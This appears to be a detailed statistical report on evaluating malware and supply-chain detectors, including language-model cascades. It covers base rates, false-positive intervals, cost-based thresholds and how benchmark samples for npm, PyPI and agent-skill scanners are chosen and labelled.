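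The arithmetic is correct. A flagged share of 0.3% is 120 alerts a second, and 2% of those is 2.4 false alerts a second. But the calculation implies that the other 118 alerts a second are real attacks, or about 10 million malicious script loads a day. It assumes that the 98% precision from the evaluation also holds for live traffic, which would require malicious scripts to be about as common there as in the evaluation.

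In March 2026, Cloudflare wrote that the network wrongly flagged less than 0.3% of all analysed traffic, though elsewhere in the announcement it gave the figure as about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, 3.5 billion scripts a day would produce about 10.5 million false alarms a day, or about 120 a second, which is 50 times the earlier estimate.

The two accounts can't both describe the same detector at the same threshold on the same traffic. If false alarms make up 0.3% of all traffic but only 2% of alerts, the network must be flagging 15% of all traffic. In 2025, Anant and colleagues reported that it classified less than 0.3% of traffic as malicious.

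The 98% most likely came from a test set with a much larger share of malicious scripts. On a balanced set, a precision of 98% and a recall of 90% would imply a false-positive rate of 1.8%. Cloudflare's 2026 figure for unique scripts, which counts each script once however often browsers load it, is 1.39%. The two rates would match if the test set had about 1.3 harmless scripts for each malicious one. This is only an inference, because Cloudflare doesn't publish the test set's composition. If it's right, the estimate of two false positives a second is far too low.

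Cloudflare may also have changed the detector or its threshold between the two announcements. In 2026, it described the network as tuned for high recall, which normally means accepting more false alarms.

Loose wording could also explain some of the gap. In 2025, Cloudflare gave 0.3% as the share of scripts flagged, but in 2026 it gave 0.3% as the share wrongly flagged. It cited the 2026 figure as evidence of high precision, although precision is the share of alerts that are correct. If both figures describe the same group of scripts, almost all the network's alerts were false. That would fit Cloudflare's 2026 explanation that alerts are more likely to be false because real attacks are infrequent.

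#### The second-stage language model

To reduce the false alarms, Cloudflare added a second stage, the open-source language model gpt-oss-120b, which can overrule the graph network's alerts. Cloudflare reports that this cut false positives from about 0.3% to 0.1% of traffic, and from 1.39% to 0.007% of unique scripts.

False positives fell threefold as a share of traffic and about 200-fold as a share of unique scripts. The difference probably comes from a small number of popular scripts. After the second stage, the harmless scripts still flagged make up 0.007% of unique scripts but 0.1% of traffic, so browsers load them about 14 times as often as the average script. An analyst who reviews each script once would benefit from nearly all of the 200-fold reduction. But if Cloudflare blocked every flagged script, it would still wrongly block about 3.5 million loads a day.

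A cascade reduces false alarms but can lower recall. Its recall is the first stage's recall multiplied by the share of detected attacks that the second stage confirms. If the graph network catches 90% of attacks and the language model confirms 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. The language model can't recover attacks that the first stage missed, because it receives only flagged scripts. Cloudflare stores every script that the network flags to check for wrongly overruled alerts, but it doesn't report the cascade's recall. It also plans to lower the first stage's threshold to catch more attacks, now that the language model removes many of the extra false alarms.

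Cloudflare's figures don't include the number of real attacks, so they don't show how many of the remaining alerts are correct. If recall stays at 90%, the second stage raises precision from 23% to 47% when one script load in 1,000 is malicious, and from 0.3% to 0.9% when one in 100,000 is.

### What zero false positives proves

A detector that never raised a false alarm would have 100% precision at any base rate. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a test in which SkillFortify, a scanner for agent skills, caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones.

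Zero false alarms in a test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless items, independently, the probability that it flags none of n items is:

(1 − f)^n

A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have a 76% chance of flagging none of 270 harmless skills. With a rate of 1%, the chance would still be nearly 7%.

Bhardwaj gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 1.40%, calculated with Wilson's method. When there are no false alarms among n harmless items, the method's upper limit is 3.84 / (n + 3.84). The rule of three, a common shortcut, divides 3 by n and gives an upper limit of 1.1% here. This is lower mainly because the rule allows a 5% chance of error on one side, while a two-sided interval allows 2.5% on each.

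The precision implied by a false-positive rate of up to 1.40% depends on how common malicious skills are in a marketplace. Bhardwaj cites two very different counts. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on the OpenClaw marketplace in early 2026 (about 12%), while another study confirmed 157 among 98,380 skills across several platforms (about 0.16%). With SkillFortify's measured recall and a false-positive rate of 1.40%, about 90% of alerts would be correct on OpenClaw, but only about 10% would be correct at the lower base rate. Because the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.40%, the test result is compatible with precision from those figures up to 100%.

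Showing that a detector has a low false-positive rate takes a large test. By the rule of three, it would have to check about 3,000 harmless items without a false alarm to show that its rate is below 0.1%, and about 300,000 to show that it meets Axelsson's target of 1 in 100,000. Datadog's result of no false alarms on 690 pull requests is consistent with a rate of about 0.4%, or higher if many of those changes were malicious.

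These limits account only for chance, and they hold only if the harmless items in the test resemble the ones the detector will scan in use. Bhardwaj generated the harmless skills with a program and designed them to contain no malicious patterns. He warns that skills from real installations would be a harder test, because legitimate skills often run other programs and connect to the network. Skills from the same generator may also be very similar, in which case 270 of them provide less evidence than 270 written by different people.

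## What errors cost and where the threshold is set

When one package in 1,000 is malicious, detector B's alerts are about ten times as likely to be correct as detector A's, but B misses four times as many attacks. The better choice for a company depends on how much a missed attack costs compared with a false alarm.

### The expected-cost formula

Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. With the base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f, a detector's errors cost on average, per scanned package:

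cost = b × (1 − r) × M + (1 − b) × f × F

In a stream of 100,000 packages with 100 malicious ones, A catches 15 more attacks than B at the price of about 1,900 more false alarms, so A is better only if a miss costs more than about 127 false alarms. This break-even point moves with the base rate:

M / F = (f of A − f of B) / (r of A − r of B) × (1 − b) / b

If one package in 10,000 is malicious, A is the better choice only if a miss does at least about 1,270 times as much harm as a false alarm. On a balanced test set, that ratio falls to 0.13, so A would be the better choice even if a false alarm did seven times as much harm as a miss.

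*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on small programs that AI agents call as tools. VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines, flagged none of 1,147 harmless repositories but caught only 4 of 2,600 malicious tools, so its accuracy was 30.7%. The most accurate option, at 81.4%, was to flag anything that at least one of six scanners flagged. By the paper's breakdown, this combination caught about 89% of the malicious tools and flagged about 66% of the harmless repositories. If 100 of every 100,000 tools were malicious, it would raise about 740 false alarms for each additional attack it caught compared with VirusTotal. A company that considered one missed attack as bad as 500 false alarms would therefore do better with VirusTotal, even though using it is close to having no scanner.

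The same costs determine the best threshold, provided the detector's score is calibrated. A score is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the packages that score 0.2 are malicious. Passing a package with a probability p of being malicious costs p × M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × F. Flagging is cheaper when:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a malicious package costs a company as much as 127 false alarms, the company should flag every package with more than a 0.8% chance of being malicious. This threshold assumes that a correct alert costs nothing and prevents all the harm.

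A score calibrated on a balanced test set is far too high for a live stream in which malicious packages are rare. In the test set, packages that score 0.9 include nine malicious ones for every harmless one. If the stream has 999 harmless packages for every malicious one, the odds that a package with that score is malicious fall to 9 in 999, a probability of about 0.9%. If a miss is as bad as 127 false alarms, an alert is justified above a probability of 1 in 128, or about 0.8%, so the package only just deserves one.

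### One detector at five thresholds

Many scores aren't calibrated, but an evaluator with enough labelled data can instead count the errors at each threshold. Montaruli and colleagues did this for their 37 days of PyPI releases. They knew of 216 malicious releases, about one in 425, from public malware databases and their own checks. The last column below shows the number of added false alarms per added detection at each step.

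| Threshold set for a false-positive rate of | Attacks caught | False alarms | False alarms per extra attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 3 |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 8 |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 523 |
| 30% | 208 | 27,478 | 1,527 |

Of the five thresholds, 1% is the cheapest if a miss costs between 8 and 523 times as much as a false alarm. A company therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of its costs to choose well.

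For PyPI's maintainers, the researchers chose a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is the best choice only if a missed attack is three to eight times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems very low for an attack on a public registry. They chose it because the maintainers have about 20 minutes a week to review alerts, at roughly a minute each. At 0.1%, the 81 false alarms take about 15 minutes a week, but reading the 92 correct alerts as well brings the total to about 33 minutes. At 1%, reviewers would need about three hours a week and would catch nearly twice as many attacks, so a registry that could pay for those hours should probably do so.

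The case for a low threshold is different at the software company in the same study, which uses 584 Python packages. Montaruli and colleagues suggest that it could even run the detector at the 30% setting, because it would get only 3.5 false alarms a day. No attack hit those packages during the test, so the gain in recall has to be estimated from the PyPI figures, where it was 5.6 percentage points. The looser setting would add about 830 false alarms a year, or 14 hours of review at a minute each. If the company faced one attack a year, it would have a 5.6% chance each year of catching an attack that the 10% setting would miss. That is about 250 hours of review per additional attack caught, which could still cost less than a serious break-in.

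### The same error in four settings

What a miss or a false alarm costs depends on what happens after the verdict.

If the detector blocks an install, a false alarm interrupts a developer's work until somebody overrules it. (When a guard model blocks requests, the person interrupted may be a security professional.) A miss lets malicious code run. OSV's *MAL-2026-542* (2026), an advisory on a malicious npm package, tells users to treat any computer that has the package as fully compromised and to replace every key and password stored there. The harm grows with the number of affected machines. In July 2026, Microsoft found that attackers had republished five versions of AsyncAPI packages within about ninety minutes. Other AsyncAPI tools install one of those packages automatically, so the attack reached developers' computers, build systems and live services whose owners may never have chosen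 the package.

An alert that goes into an analyst's queue takes minutes of the analyst's time if it is false. But a correct alert helps only once somebody reads it. In PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023), most responses to malware reports took less than about eight hours. One report in 2024 waited about 6,000 minutes, more than four days, over the July 4th holiday weekend, according to PyPI (2024). In the attack on the packages litellm and telnyx, 1 hour 45 minutes passed between upload and the first report, and another 1 hour 57 minutes passed before PyPI took the project out of circulation, according to PyPI (2026). Anyone who installed the package in that time was as exposed as if no one had noticed the attack. PyPI therefore recommends dependency cooldowns, which make an installer skip very recent releases and so give a company more time to review alerts.

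A false alarm that leads a registry to remove a package affects everyone who depends on that package. In July 2025, npm removed Stylus, a tool for writing website stylesheets, although it had never contained malicious code. Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage* describes about 12 hours in which developers could not build software that relied on Stylus. The outage also gave attackers a chance to offer malicious "workarounds". The maintainers had to campaign on social media before npm restored the package.

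PyPI has made this kind of error less harmful. PyPI (2024) describes a quarantine status that hides a project from installation tools. An administrator can reverse a quarantine, whereas PyPI's Fiedler, quoted by Socket, calls removal "a destructive action". Reports from certain trusted reporters can now trigger a quarantine automatically. F is lower for a quarantine than for a removal, so the threshold can be lower too. PyPI still seems to have been cautious early on. According to a press account on CISO2CISO, all but one of the first 140 or so projects it quarantined contained malware.

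A false alarm does the least harm when it only produces a **warning to the developer**, who can click past it. She can also click past a correct warning, so if developers heed half of their warnings, a detector with a recall of 95% prevents fewer than half of the attacks. Frequent false warnings probably lower the share they heed, as Axelsson's examples from power stations and ships suggest. If so, a thousand false warnings do more than a thousand times the harm of one, which the formula's fixed F cannot express.

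### What registry moderators will accept

Vu, Newman and Meyers interviewed PyPI's administrators and maintainers for *Bad Snakes* (2023), a study of malware scanning on the registry. According to the abstract, the interviewees considered even a 0.01% false-positive rate unacceptably high. *Ubuntu Security Podcast 221* quotes another version of the abstract that gives the figure as 0.1%.

A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would pass one test and fail the other. The 20-minute weekly budget fits the higher figure better. On the stream Montaruli and colleagues scanned, a rate of 0.1% means about 17 false alarms a week, which would use up most of the budget, while 0.01% means about two. Administrators may also object to false alarms for other reasons, such as the risk of removing someone's legitimate project.

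The tools in the study had false-positive rates of 15% to 97%, far above either limit. Newman told Dark Reading that the people who would have to read the alerts are volunteers with many other duties, and that "the return on effort just isn't there". These are views from one registry, and moderators at a registry with paid reviewers could reasonably accept a higher rate.

### SkillGate and severity levels

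False alarms also matter for a tool that screens agent skills on a developer's machine, since each one can stop an installation. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests a scanner of the same name on 1,500 harmless skill files from public repositories and 150 malicious ones that people wrote for the benchmark. The scanner is a cascade, like Cloudflare's. It searches each file for 530 suspicious patterns and passes files without a match. For the rest, it sends the text around each match to GPT-5.4 mini, which returns a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1.

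| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | False alarms | High or critical false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.13% | 17 | 3 |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner with a language model | 18.0% | 0.73% | 11 | 11 |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner, medium severity and above | 47.3% | 17.4% | 261 | 19 |
| ClawVet | 89.3% | 50.4% | 756 | 296 |

Skill Scanner with the language model has the lowest false-positive rate, but only because it rarely flags anything. SkillGate caught about 88 more attacks and raised only six more false alarms, which is almost always worthwhile, however a company weighs the two kinds of error. ClawVet caught about 19 more attacks than SkillGate but raised 739 more false alarms, or about 40 per extra attack. That could be acceptable to a company that fears a stolen key far more than an interrupted installation. At a base rate of one in 1,000, however, ClawVet would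 raise about 4,000 more false alarms for each extra attack it caught.

SkillGate's language model involves the same trade-off. Pattern matching alone caught 135 attacks and flagged 406 harmless files. The model removed 389 of those false alarms but overruled about 20 correct alerts. Yang and colleagues call this strongly favourable, although they treat recall as the most important measure. With the benchmark's mix of malicious and harmless files, the model is worth using only if a miss is less than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, that limit would rise to about 2,000 times, and their judgement would be much easier to defend.

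Many scanners grade their findings by severity instead of giving a score. Skill Scanner's levels are "info", "low", "medium", "high" and "critical", and a company sets a threshold by choosing the lowest level it will act on. Raising the threshold from "medium" to "high" cut Skill Scanner's false-positive rate from 17.4% to 1.27%, but it also cut recall from 47.3% to 6.7%, and there is no setting in between. At "info", the scanner flagged 86% of harmless files and only 82% of malicious ones, so a file with a finding was slightly less likely to be malicious than a file without one.

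Severity usually describes how much damage a finding would do if it were real, but a threshold requires the probability that it is real. In the cost formula, greater damage means a larger M, which justifies an alert at a lower probability. If a scanner reports both severity and probability, a company can take both into account. A rule such as "block only critical findings" substitutes severity for probability, so it can let through a near-certain attack of medium severity.

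A detector can also respond differently to findings of different severity. SkillGate's default policy blocks a file if the model calls it malicious with a confidence of at least 0.7. It quarantines suspicious files for human review at a confidence of at least 0.5 and only warns about them below that. Yang and colleagues argue that only about three of the 17 false alarms would block a developer, since 13 were of medium severity and one was low. But SkillGate's wrapper for the usual installation command also aborts the installation for a "quarantine" verdict. Under the policy they propose, which quarantines medium findings, about 16 of the 17 would interrupt someone. They also compare the three severe false alarms with SkillGate's full recall of 76.9%, which counts attacks flagged at any level, so the share of attacks that SkillGate would block outright may be lower.

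### Thresholds chosen on the test data

An evaluator who has the labels of the test items can try every threshold and publish the best result. That result overstates how well the detector will do on new items, because the threshold was fitted to chance features of the sample. For example, if the threshold is set just above the highest score among 200 harmless packages, the false-positive rate on the test is zero. But a new harmless package from the same source is as likely as any of those 200 to have the highest score of all 201. The expected false-positive rate is therefore 1 in 201, or about 0.5%, which is five times the rate that PyPI's maintainers could barely handle.

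Yang and colleagues set SkillGate's threshold at 0.70 on separate development data before testing, and got an F1 of 0.817. The best threshold on the test set, about 0.14, would have given an F1 of 0.842, with a recall of 82.4% and a false-positive rate of 1.33%. Some of that gain may be real, and an operator who wants more recall could try the lower threshold. But reporting 0.842 as SkillGate's result would be misleading, because finding that threshold required the test set's labels, and users don't have labels for the code they will scan after deployment.

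For ClawVet and for Skill Scanner with the language model, the paper uses the thresholds that performed best on the test set. According to the paper, this favours the rivals and makes the comparison conservative. That is true for the measure the thresholds maximised, probably F1, but not for the false-positive rate. ClawVet flags 50.4% of harmless files at its threshold. A stricter threshold would lower its F1 but produce fewer false alarms, and a buyer who cares mostly about interruptions would want to see the false-positive rate at that stricter threshold.

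Results on development data overstate a detector's accuracy. SkillGate's chosen configuration had a recall of 97.2% and no false alarms on its development set, but a recall of 76.9% and 17 false alarms on the benchmark. Overfitting need not explain the whole gap, because the development set may have been easier.

When a language model classifies the files, results can vary between runs even if the threshold is fixed in advance. In three runs within three weeks, SkillGate raised 7, 24 and 20 false alarms on the same 1,500 files, possibly because OpenAI updated the model in between. The published false-alarm rate of 1.13% is the average of the three runs, which ranged from about 0.5% to 1.6%.

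## How the malicious and harmless samples are chosen and labelled

A detector's recall and false-positive rate depend on which items the test set contains, but not on the share that are malicious. One detector described below missed 7% of the malicious files in a balanced set, but 37% when the researchers kept only the largest files.

### Public collections of known malware

Registries delete malicious packages once somebody reports them, so researchers have to find the code elsewhere. Guo and colleagues took 5,004 malicious versions for their npm benchmark from five academic collections. For another 4,547, they looked up names and version numbers in public advisories from OSV and the security company Snyk, then retrieved the code from mirrors, which copy the registry and often keep what it deletes.

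The benchmark includes 7,288 harmless packages and 6,420 of these 9,551 versions, all of which public sources had listed as malicious. The researchers removed 262 duplicates and 1,502 placeholders, which npm publishes in place of the malicious code it deletes. They also removed 1,367 versions because fewer than two of three experts found a recognisable malicious action. Without these checks, a detector that correctly classified a placeholder as harmless would be counted as having missed malicious code.

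These collections also contain only attacks that somebody noticed, and cleaning can't fix that. If scanners found many of them, other scanners that look for similar signs will probably score well too. A detector's recall on such a set is the share of known attacks it catches, and its recall on all attacks is probably lower.

### Copies from one campaign

Attackers often publish the same code under many names. When Guo and colleagues extracted the code around 17,285 suspicious locations in the malicious packages they studied, they found only 5,699 different snippets. Some of this repetition comes from attackers who imitate the names of popular packages and change only the name each time.

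A single campaign can dominate a test set. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first wave of Shai-Hulud, a 2025 campaign on npm, reached more than 1,150 packages and the second reached another 796. Suppose a test set contained 1,946 of these packages and 1,000 unrelated malicious ones. A detector that caught half of the unrelated packages would have a recall of 83% if it also caught every Shai-Hulud package, and 17% if it missed them all. If each wave were counted as one attack, recall would be about 50% in both cases.

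A registry needs the count by package to know what share of malicious uploads a detector would have stopped. The count by campaign is more informative for a buyer who wants to know how the detector would handle the next campaign, because a thousand near-identical copies provide little more evidence than one.

To test CASHEWS, a program that unscrambles and shortens JavaScript files before a language model judges them, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues started with 7,262 npm packages that human reviewers or OSV had confirmed as malicious. They removed repeats from the same campaign and packages whose harmful code was not in a JavaScript file, which left 2,442 malicious files. They then added the same number of harmless files, for a total of 4,884. The two-thirds reduction overstates the number of repeats because it includes packages removed for either reason. The paper doesn't report how many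 packages each step removed or how the researchers picked the harmless files.

### Generated samples

Researchers can also have a language model write new malware. Hu and colleagues generated 1,300 malicious tools for AI agents, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm. An automated checker ran each tool to confirm that it did the intended harm, and rejected tools that were too similar in structure to earlier ones. Running the tools makes the labels unusually reliable, and generating them means the test can include attacks that nobody has yet found in real use.

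The drawback is that the researchers decide how common each kind of attack is. Cisco's MCP Scanner caught 30% of the 1,300 tools. It caught 95% of the tools in the four kinds that communicate over a network, such as those that send files to an attacker, but only 13 of the 900 tools in the other nine. In the npm benchmark, about two thirds of the malicious packages send data to an attacker. If malicious agent tools have a similar mix, the scanner's recall in use could be more than twice as high as in this test.

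Hu and colleagues also inserted the generated malicious functions into 5,727 real tools. They had only 100 functions for each kind of harm, so they used most of them four or five times. As a result, this set contains many copies of the same harmful code in different tools.

The surrounding code can also trigger alerts. Bandit, a scanner for insecure Python code, flagged none of the 100 generated tools that encrypt a user's files. When the researchers inserted the same kind of function into real tools, Bandit flagged 69% of them. But it also flagged about 63% of the harmless repositories, so the harmless code around the attack probably triggered most of those detections. Hu and colleagues mention this effect as one reason some detectors seem to do better on the real tools.

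### Popular and random harmless packages

For the harmless samples, Guo and colleagues used the latest versions of 7,288 of the most downloaded npm packages, and *Cutting the Gordian Knot* used 11,988 popular packages from PyPI. Popular packages are unlikely to contain undiscovered malware, because so many people use them. Both papers also cite earlier studies in which popular packages triggered more false alarms than random ones. Guo and colleagues therefore consider their precision figures conservative.

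That is plausible for rule-based scanners, because popular packages tend to contain more code and so give rules more places to match. It may not hold for every detector. Montaruli and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged only about 3% of the packages that a large company used, although its threshold was meant to give a rate of 10%. This may be because the company's packages were better established than most on PyPI. A classifier trained with popular packages as its harmless examples may well classify such packages more accurately than obscure ones.

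A list of popular packages also leaves out some of the harmless code that causes false alarms in practice. All 31 false alarms in *MalGuard*'s scan of PyPI were test demos or pranks, which are unlikely to appear among the most downloaded packages. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that precision could differ for rarely downloaded packages.

A random sample of packages would include demos and pranks, but its labels would be less certain. If one package in 1,000 is malicious, a sample of 7,288 would contain about seven attacks. One version of the detector SAP raised about five false alarms on the 7,288 popular npm packages. If it raised as many on the random sample and also flagged seven attacks that the evaluators had labelled harmless, its apparent false-positive rate would more than double, so someone would have to check at least the flagged packages by hand.

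The kind of software sampled also affects the false-positive rate. In tests by Hu and colleagues, AntGroup's MCPScan wrongly flagged 26% of the repositories with communication tools and 55% of those with file-system tools. An evaluator could roughly double MCPScan's measured rate by choosing the second category instead of the first.

### Hard negatives

Hard negatives are harmless items that resemble malicious ones, and which items are hard depends on the detector. For example, a crude rule might flag every npm package with an installation script. In the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, 81.6% of the malicious versions declare one, and the paper cites an estimate that only 2.2% of all npm packages do. The well-known tools husky, patch-package and prisma are hard negatives for this rule because they use installation scripts for ordinary purposes.

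The table shows how the rule would score on balanced test sets that differ only in their harmless samples. Its recall is 81.6% on all of them.

| Harmless half | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random npm packages | 2.2% | 97% | 0.89 |
| Half with installation scripts | 50% | 62% | 0.70 |
| All with installation scripts | 100% | 45% | 0.58 |

When the harmless packages are chosen at random, this one-line rule has about the same F1 as the best version of SAP had on the npm benchmark. It does worse than chance when they are all hard negatives, because it flags every harmless package but misses some malicious ones.

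Some harmless samples are hard negatives for language models in particular. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues describe a harmless package, @kittycad/lib, that the model called malicious just because it contains a block of encoded program code. Their balanced set also contains many easy negatives. At least 609 of its 2,442 harmless files use none of the sensitive operations that CASHEWS searches for, such as running commands or writing files.

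A test with many hard negatives helps engineers find what their detector confuses with malware. But the false-positive rate on such a test is a poor forecast of how many false alarms a company will get, because most of the code the company scans will be easier to classify. A test meant to forecast false alarms should use harmless samples that resemble the code the company scans.

### File names as a shortcut

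A classifier can score well by learning a shortcut, a feature that separates a dataset's malicious samples from its harmless ones but has little to do with malice. Lopatkin and colleagues found one when they reproduced CEREBRO, an earlier classifier that reads a text description of a package's behaviour. The description included file and function names. With those names, F1 was 1.00 on JavaScript packages and 0.97 on Python packages. The baseline they then built without names scored 0.948 on JavaScript and 0.885 on Python.

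The model had learned that words such as "session", "init" and "setup" were common in the names of harmless files, while "encrypt" and "s3" were more common in malicious ones. This caused both false positives and false negatives. For example, the model classified the malicious package tiktok_session_lite_sdk as harmless with a score of 0.9995, mainly because the name contained "session". After the engineers removed the names and retrained the model, it classified the package as malicious with a score of 0.833, based mostly on the package's network activity.

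An ordinary test set can't reveal this kind of shortcut because its packages come from the same sources as the training packages. A word associated with harmless code in the training data is usually associated with it in the test set too. An attacker can give a file any name, so they could use such a word to make malicious code look harmless to the model.

The difference between 1.00 and 0.948 only roughly measures what the names contributed. The baseline also judges single files, whereas CEREBRO judged whole packages, and Lopatkin and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly. CEREBRO had an F1 of only 0.739 (99% precision, 59% recall) in the npm benchmark by Guo and colleagues, who ran it with help from its authors. That result doesn't isolate the effect of names either, partly because much of the malware was newer than CEREBRO's training data.

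The choice of harmless packages can also create shortcuts. SAP counts "dangerous" words and blocks of encoded text, but Guo and colleagues found that both counts were higher in their harmless packages than in the malicious ones, probably because the harmless packages were popular ones, which are larger. A classifier trained on this data could learn that small packages are malicious. It would then do well on the benchmark but flag the small demos that people upload to registries every day.

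### Large files in the CASHEWS test

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues report most of their results on the 512 files in their set that are longer than 25,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They tested three language models as detectors. In one test, they asked each model to rate a file in a single prompt. The table shows the share of malicious files that each model missed without CASHEWS.

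| Model | Missed, all 4,884 files | Missed, 512 large files |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7.2% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.3% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.5% | 34.3% |

The results differ mainly because about 30% of the large files did not fit into the models' input, and the researchers counted those files as passed. The models' ranking also changes. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed the most attacks in the full set but the fewest among the large files, where it led GPT-5 nano by only about four files out of 166.

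The choice of files even determines whether CASHEWS seems to help. When GPT-5.6 Luna judged files in three steps, preprocessing lowered the share of missed attacks from 28.3% to 22.3% on large files, but raised it from 9.5% to 13.2% on the full set. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues report both results and say that CASHEWS is designed mainly for large files. A company that read only the abstract, which gives the large-file results, might run it on all files and catch fewer attacks.

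### Project Ire on drivers and on hard files

Microsoft tested Project Ire, its prototype for analysing compiled programs, on two collections:

| | Windows drivers | Hard-target files |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 4% |

The reported rates imply that slightly more than half of the files were malicious in both tests, so the base rate doesn't explain the difference. The files were also very different. In the driver test, the malicious files came from Living off the Land Drivers, a public database of drivers that attackers use to get around security controls, and the harmless ones came from Windows Update. Because the sources differed, clues such as a driver's publisher may have made the two groups easier to tell apart, though Microsoft doesn't say whether Project Ire used such clues.

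The hard-target test used nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's automated tools could classify and that were waiting for expert review. The files dated from after the training cutoff of the language models that Project Ire uses, so the models' training data could not have covered them. Because Microsoft changed the file type, difficulty and age together, the results can't show how much each contributed to the fall in recall.

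Neither recall figure predicts how much malware Project Ire would catch if it scanned everything on a customer's computer. The 26% better indicates its value as an extra step after Microsoft's other tools. On the hard-target files, Project Ire found roughly 570 malicious programs and raised about 70 false alarms, which could save reviewers a lot of work. This result doesn't show that Project Ire is better than the other tools, because Microsoft selected only files that those tools had not classified.

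### AWS's Deception Benchmark

AWS applied a similar filter when it built the Deception Benchmark, which tests whether language models can tell vulnerable code from safe code that looks vulnerable. AWS generated samples, tested them on frontier models, made them harder, and dropped any that a model easily got right. The benchmark tests for accidental flaws, not malice, but the filter would have the same effect on malicious code. The benchmark has 14,822 samples, of which 9,695 count towards the score.

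In 6,988 of the scored samples, the vulnerable and safe versions differ by a subtle fix. For example, a web application may put a visitor's input into a database query in a way that looks dangerous but is safe because the database treats the input only as data. In the other 2,707, whether the code is vulnerable depends on its environment. The same code may be exploitable on one network but harmless on another that has a rule blocking the attack.

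AWS tested 12 models with two prompts, a direct request for a verdict and a "proof-of-exploit" prompt. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Direct: accuracy | Direct: false positives | Direct: missed | Proof: accuracy | Proof: false positives | Proof: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 5.2% | 79.3% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.2% | 81.0% | 1.5% | 77.7% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
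| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.8% | 95.7% | 0.2% | 75.8% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.8% | 84.2% | 1.1% | 72.2% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |

With the direct prompt, most models flagged nearly everything. AWS reports that their precision was mostly in the mid-50s and concludes that an alert is about as likely to be wrong as right. That conclusion applies only to this set, where about half of the samples are vulnerable and flagging everything would give a precision of about 50%. The safe half consists of hard negatives, so GPT-5.6 Sol's false-positive rate of 92.5% doesn't mean that it would flag 92.5% of ordinary safe code.

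The filter can also distort the ranking of models. Suppose models X and Y each judge 900 of 1,000 samples correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If the benchmark builder uses X as the filter and deletes 80% of the samples that X gets right, the remaining 280 include all 100 of X's errors, and X's accuracy falls to 64%. Y's accuracy on the same samples is still about 90%, so Y scores 26 points higher even though the two models were equally accurate on the full set.

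In AWS's results, Llama 3.3 70B beat GPT-5.6 Sol with both prompts, although it is a much older and smaller model. Claude Opus 5 led with both prompts, and with the direct prompt it was more than 14 points ahead of the next model. These results could reflect real differences in how well the models judge code, but AWS's filter could also have favoured models that weren't used in it. Readers can't tell which explanation is right because AWS's announcement doesn't name the filter models.

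Comparing two prompts for the same model is safer, because both are tested on the same selected samples. The proof-of-exploit prompt cut GPT-5.4's false-positive rate from 81.0% to 10.1% but raised its share of missed vulnerabilities from 1.5% to 33.6%. Both changes could be larger or smaller on ordinary code.

### Harmless packages labelled as malicious

If a share m of the items labelled malicious are actually harmless, the recall that an evaluator measures is:

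measured recall = (1 − m) × r + m × f

The experts who reviewed package versions for the npm benchmark rejected 1,367 of them, or 17.6%. If the same share of samples labelled malicious were actually harmless, detector A from the earlier examples, with a true recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%, would appear to catch only 79% of malicious packages. The scanner Packj, which flags 98.7% of malicious packages and about 86% of harmless ones, would still appear to catch 96%.

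Wrong labels of this kind therefore lower the scores of accurate detectors most, because a correct verdict on a mislabelled package counts as a miss. The calculation assumes that detectors treat the mislabelled packages like any other harmless ones, but these packages probably look more suspicious, which would reduce the gap.

Expert reviewers can miss malware. The experts who checked the npm benchmark spent about 287 hours on 7,787 versions, or just over two minutes per version. To work that fast, they judged only the places where GuardDog or OSSGadget located sensitive operations. Guo and colleagues later tested both scanners on the same benchmark. If the experts rejected some real malware because neither scanner flagged the harmful lines, the recall measured for both scanners would be too high. At least one of the two scanners detected all but 68 of the 6,420 malicious versions in the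 final benchmark.

### Scanner and model verdicts as the correct answer

Some researchers save time by using automated tools to decide which samples are malicious. *Towards Classifying Benign And Malicious Packages Using Machine Learning* (2025) describes a dataset of 1,170 malicious and 999 harmless packages. The paper collects known malware and also labels packages by their features. For example, a package counts as malicious if it contacts a domain that VirusTotal has flagged or runs sensitive commands such as curl, which downloads files.

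Many harmless packages download files. If a benchmark labels packages as malicious because they download files, an alert on one of these harmless packages would count as a correct detection. A classifier that receives the features used for labelling can also score well by learning the labelling rule, whether or not that rule identifies malware.

Relying on VirusTotal alone for labels would miss new attacks. It flagged almost none of the malicious tools generated by Hu and colleagues, even though they counted a single alert from any of its antivirus engines as a detection. An evaluator who used its verdicts as the correct answers would label nearly all of those tools harmless and count a better detector's correct alerts as false alarms.

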